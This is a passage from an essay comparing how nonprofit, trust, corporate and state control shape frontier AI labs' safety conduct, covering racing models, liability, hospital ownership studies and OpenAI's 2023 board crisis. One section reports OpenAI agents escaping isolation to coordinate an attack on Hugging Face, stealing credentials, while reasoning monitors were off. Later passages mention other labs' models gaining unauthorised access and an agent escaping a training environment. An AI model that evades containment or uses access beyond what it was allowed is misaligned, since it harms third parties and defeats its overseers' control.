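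Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this idea into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which Felstead cites. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and the winner avoids disaster with probability s. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and its rival takes no precautions, the leader must keep its safety level below 0.3 to win, which makes the chance of disaster more than 70%.

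The amount of safety a team will give up depends on its "enmity", e, or how much it minds losing. It values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. So it would rather win with safety level s than let a rival win with safety level r whenever:

s > (1 − e) × r

Suppose the rival would be fairly careful, with a safety level r of 0.8. A team with an enmity of 0.1 would rather lose than win with a safety level below 0.72. A team with an enmity of 0.9 would rather win at any safety level above 0.08, even if that meant a 90% chance of disaster.

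Profit can raise enmity, since shareholders and employees with stock get rich only if their own company does well. But the model doesn't include profit, and a war or a personal feud could raise enmity just as much, so the model is a better argument against racing than against companies.

### Reasons to expect companies to be careful

A company that causes harm can lose customers and lawsuits. Felstead accepts that safety can be profitable if the market demands it or if a company fears costly regulation. These incentives work best for ordinary failures, such as a coding agent that deletes a customer's database.

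It works badly for catastrophes, because a court can't take more than the company has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $10 billion:

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The owners would therefore count only a twentieth of the risk. A nonprofit has the same problem, and governments are often harder to sue than a company or a nonprofit.

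People who work at the companies don't seem to care less about safety than outsiders do. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts whether AGI laboratories should adopt each of 50 safety practices, and 51 replied. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), laboratory staff averaged 1.54, people in civil society 1.36 and academics 1.16. The difference is less certain than the reported significance tests suggest, because the tests pooled the ratings instead of comparing one average per person. Agreeing with a safety practice in an anonymous survey also doesn't commit anyone to adopting it.

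Nonprofits can race too. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while a nonprofit board had full control of the company, and ChatGPT did more than any other product to speed up the competition. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said the board learned about the release on Twitter.

Governments have their own reasons to hurry. In January 1986 NASA was behind on its launch schedule when engineers at a contractor, Morton Thiokol, advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, the contractor's managers withdrew it, and seven astronauts died. Governments can also hide their mistakes more easily than companies. In 1949 the US government released radioactive iodine from its Hanford plutonium site to test ways of detecting Soviet plants, and the public didn't find out until 1986.

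The other objection to a state project is that it would concentrate power. A government already has an army, a police force and the ability to make laws, and it can use them to restrain a company that builds AGI. If the government built AGI itself, only courts, voters and other countries could restrain it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) makes the related argument that commercial competition helps keep power from becoming concentrated. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and competition would stop protecting anyone if one company got far enough ahead.

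Competition also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. Felstead explains that an agreement to pause development could look like an illegal restriction of output under antitrust law, and that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating. A government running a single project could simply stop, though it might not want to if China were close behind.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

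Health care offers much better data on corporate form than AI does, because nonprofits, companies and governments all run similar institutions. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies comparing mortality rates* (Devereaux et al., 2002) combined 15 studies of private American hospitals. These covered 38 million patients and more than 26,000 hospitals, many of which must have appeared in more than one study. After adjusting for differences between patients, the review found that adults were 2% more likely to die in for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). If 5,000 out of 100,000 patients would die in nonprofit hospitals, about 5,100 would die in for-profit ones.

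The gap seems to be wider in nursing homes. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies. In 40 of them, every statistically significant comparison favoured nonprofits, while three consistently favoured for-profit homes. Nonprofits had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure sores. This fits Hansmann's theory of contract failure, since a frail resident may be unable to judge the care or move elsewhere.

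The type of for-profit owner matters as well. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta et al., 2024) found that short-stay patients were about 11% more likely to die in nursing homes that private equity firms had bought, after using patients' distance from each home to correct for differences in who went where. Private equity firms usually borrow heavily and aim to sell within a few years, unlike many other for-profit owners. Anthropic, Alphabet and xAI therefore may not act alike, even though all three can pay profits.

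Hospitals that changed form are a closer comparison with OpenAI, because researchers can compare each hospital with its own past. *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan, 2002) found that deaths rose and staffing fell in the first year or two after a hospital became for-profit, and that the decline in quality was much smaller afterwards. Karen Joynt and colleagues (2014) compared 237 later conversions with 631 similar hospitals that hadn't converted. The converted hospitals' finances improved, and their death rates didn't rise relative to the others'.

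Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) helps explain why the differences between for-profits and nonprofits are often small. California had begun paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. For-profit and nonprofit hospitals responded about equally strongly, attracting the most profitable of these patients away from public hospitals. Public hospitals responded much less, largely because local governments took the extra money.

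These studies suggest that corporate form usually has a small effect, and a larger one where customers can't judge quality. Frontier AI is hard for customers to judge. Hospitals also have licensed staff, detailed regulations and decades of data on what goes wrong, and AI laboratories have less of all three, so the effect of form could be much bigger in AI. It could also be smaller, if all the laboratories are racing so hard that none has much freedom to choose.

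Research on benefit corporations offers less evidence about conduct. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray checked 100 benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten had published the public benefit report their states required. Most were small companies with few resources, and the laws were new. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that ordinary venture capital firms were willing to invest in public benefit corporations, so those firms presumably didn't expect the form to cost them much.

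### Five days in November 2023

The clearest test of nonprofit control in AI began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision: Helen Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned from the company the same day.

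OpenAI's board controlled the company through the nonprofit and had the legal right to appoint or remove its chief executive without anyone else's consent. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the chief executive's removal only shortly before the public did.

Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept. The board couldn't stop them from leaving, even though it had the power to choose who ran OpenAI. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so it could plausibly have rebuilt much of the laboratory in-house.

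Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Many were loyal to Altman or angry at the board's refusal to explain itself, so money may not have been their main motive. But a nonprofit without a for-profit subsidiary would have had no shares to sell and no partner like Microsoft, so its staff would have had less reason to rebel and fewer places to move as a group.

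*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, from the Harvard Law Review, argues that Altman returned to OpenAI because Microsoft had power as an investor and supplier and because the workforce was irreplaceable. It links the episode to "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the way market pressure wears away a company's social mission. It also asks whether AI companies have been solving the wrong problem by weakening their shareholders. That is a good question, because OpenAI's structure protected the board from investors' votes but not from pressure by Microsoft and employees.

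It is less clear that the board was defending safety. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, and had done so because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important partners, and hadn't expected to destabilise the company. Fan and Nguyen, in a Harvard law journal, put more of the blame on OpenAI's structure, arguing that pairing a nonprofit with a for-profit company led to friction on the board.

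The board did get some concessions. Altman initially returned without his board seat and accepted the investigation, though he rejoined the board in March 2024. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left. A board with a stronger case or a better explanation might have won. Even so, future directors will know that they could lose the laboratory by using their main legal power.

### The OpenAI Foundation's record

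The Foundation's safety committee can formally ask OpenAI to delay a model, which is less drastic than dismissing the chief executive. Not For Private Gain cites testimony by Zico Kolter that the committee has made two such requests and the company didn't push back. This is the best evidence so far that nonprofit control changes what OpenAI does. Nobody has published which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to tell whether they hurt the company much.

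The committee's most serious test came in summer 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked another company. During training and testing, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code. It took OpenAI a week to realise that its models were responsible.

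Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was avoidable. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. The systems that monitor models' written reasoning weren't running on those tests.

It isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A right to stop dangerous work is of little use to directors who don't know about it. The board had the same problem in 2022, when it learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

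The attack is weaker evidence that OpenAI's corporate form was to blame, because laboratories with different structures also failed to contain their models. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, Anthropic has a trust, and Meta has an ordinary controlling shareholder. Anthropic's and Meta's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left the models unconfined, though OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious.

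Critics published an *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) for the anniversary of the restructuring. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI probably wrote it, since the report card mentions its authors' May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Economic Security Project describes a similar letter from the coalition. According to LAist, EyesOnOpenAI has more than 60 member nonprofits in California and wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity.

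The *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI meets the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. It also objects to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras, which is a serious conflict of interest but would be one at an ordinary company too.

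The grade for safety is harsher. The paper notes that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years and removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement. But OpenAI dissolved two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, when the nonprofit still had full control and the profit caps still applied. The restructuring can't have caused those decisions, and the older, stricter form didn't prevent them.

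Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, is unusually worried about AI. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices. He evidently thinks the committee can make a difference. He also asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, but so far they can verify very little of what the committee does.

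Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the OpenAI Foundation could sell its 26% stake and still control the company's board. She sees this as a matter for the financial regulator, since other investors would be subject to that control. The sale might improve safety, because the Foundation would then oversee the company without profiting from faster growth.

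### Anthropic's trust

There appears to be no public case of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust overruling the company's management. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trust would presumably have to do so through the directors it elects.

The trustees' silence is hard to interpret. They may agree with management, persuade it in private, or be reluctant to provoke a crisis like OpenAI's. The trust agreement is secret, and loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If so, the trustees would have another reason to avoid a fight.

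Anthropic's November 2026 share sale makes the trust's job harder. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the sale to put increasing pressure on the company's unusual structure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Public stockholders can't vote the trust out, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the value of its employees' stock.

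### Competition, law and leadership

Employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' safeguards will be enough. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and those who knew the models best feared that executives would choose profits over safety. People who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, if corporate form made a large difference, the complaints at the two companies would probably differ more.

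OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have slowed down. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The same day, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

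These pauses count against Lévesque's conclusion that money always wins, though a company might also pause to avoid an expensive scandal. The pauses were fairly short. The best open-weight model was about three months behind in early December, so a six-week delay uses up roughly half the lead over its developer. OpenAI and Google are much closer to Anthropic than that, and a long pause by any of the three would probably let the others pass it.

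OpenAI says that competition drives AI progress and that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. It wants all laboratories to accept shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, so that careful laboratories don't fall behind. Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't propose who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the limits. OpenAI's leaders are in effect saying that good intentions, and presumably a nonprofit parent, aren't enough to keep a laboratory careful while its rivals are free to continue.

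Laws can bind companies of any corporate form, but they often require less than companies promise voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, it omits the older framework's commitment to stop development when a model reaches certain critical capabilities, and it mostly covers models released to the public. OpenAI faces penalties only for breaking the new framework. Companies may also break their legal commitments if no one enforces them. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to.

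Direct government orders have had faster effects than corporate form. The export controls of June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw two models, regardless of who elected its board.

Leadership matters too, as Anthropic's early history shows. Its founders held Claude back until after ChatGPT came out, though the company's legal form did not require them to. Competition then made such caution harder for the same people in the same kind of company.

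In a survey of corporate governance summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Cihon, Schuett and Baum cover nine types of actors that can influence AI companies from inside or outside. They find that the best results often come when several types act together. In the 2023 crisis, by contrast, OpenAI's directors acted without support from employees or the company's main partner.

Competition and law probably affect how laboratories behave more than corporate form does, and leadership explains much of what they do when they have a choice. Form matters most when managers want to release a profitable model and someone with a legal right to object thinks it is too dangerous. A nonprofit parent or a trust could then prevent a disaster that an ordinary company's board would allow, as long as its directors know enough to object and the staff don't quit in response.
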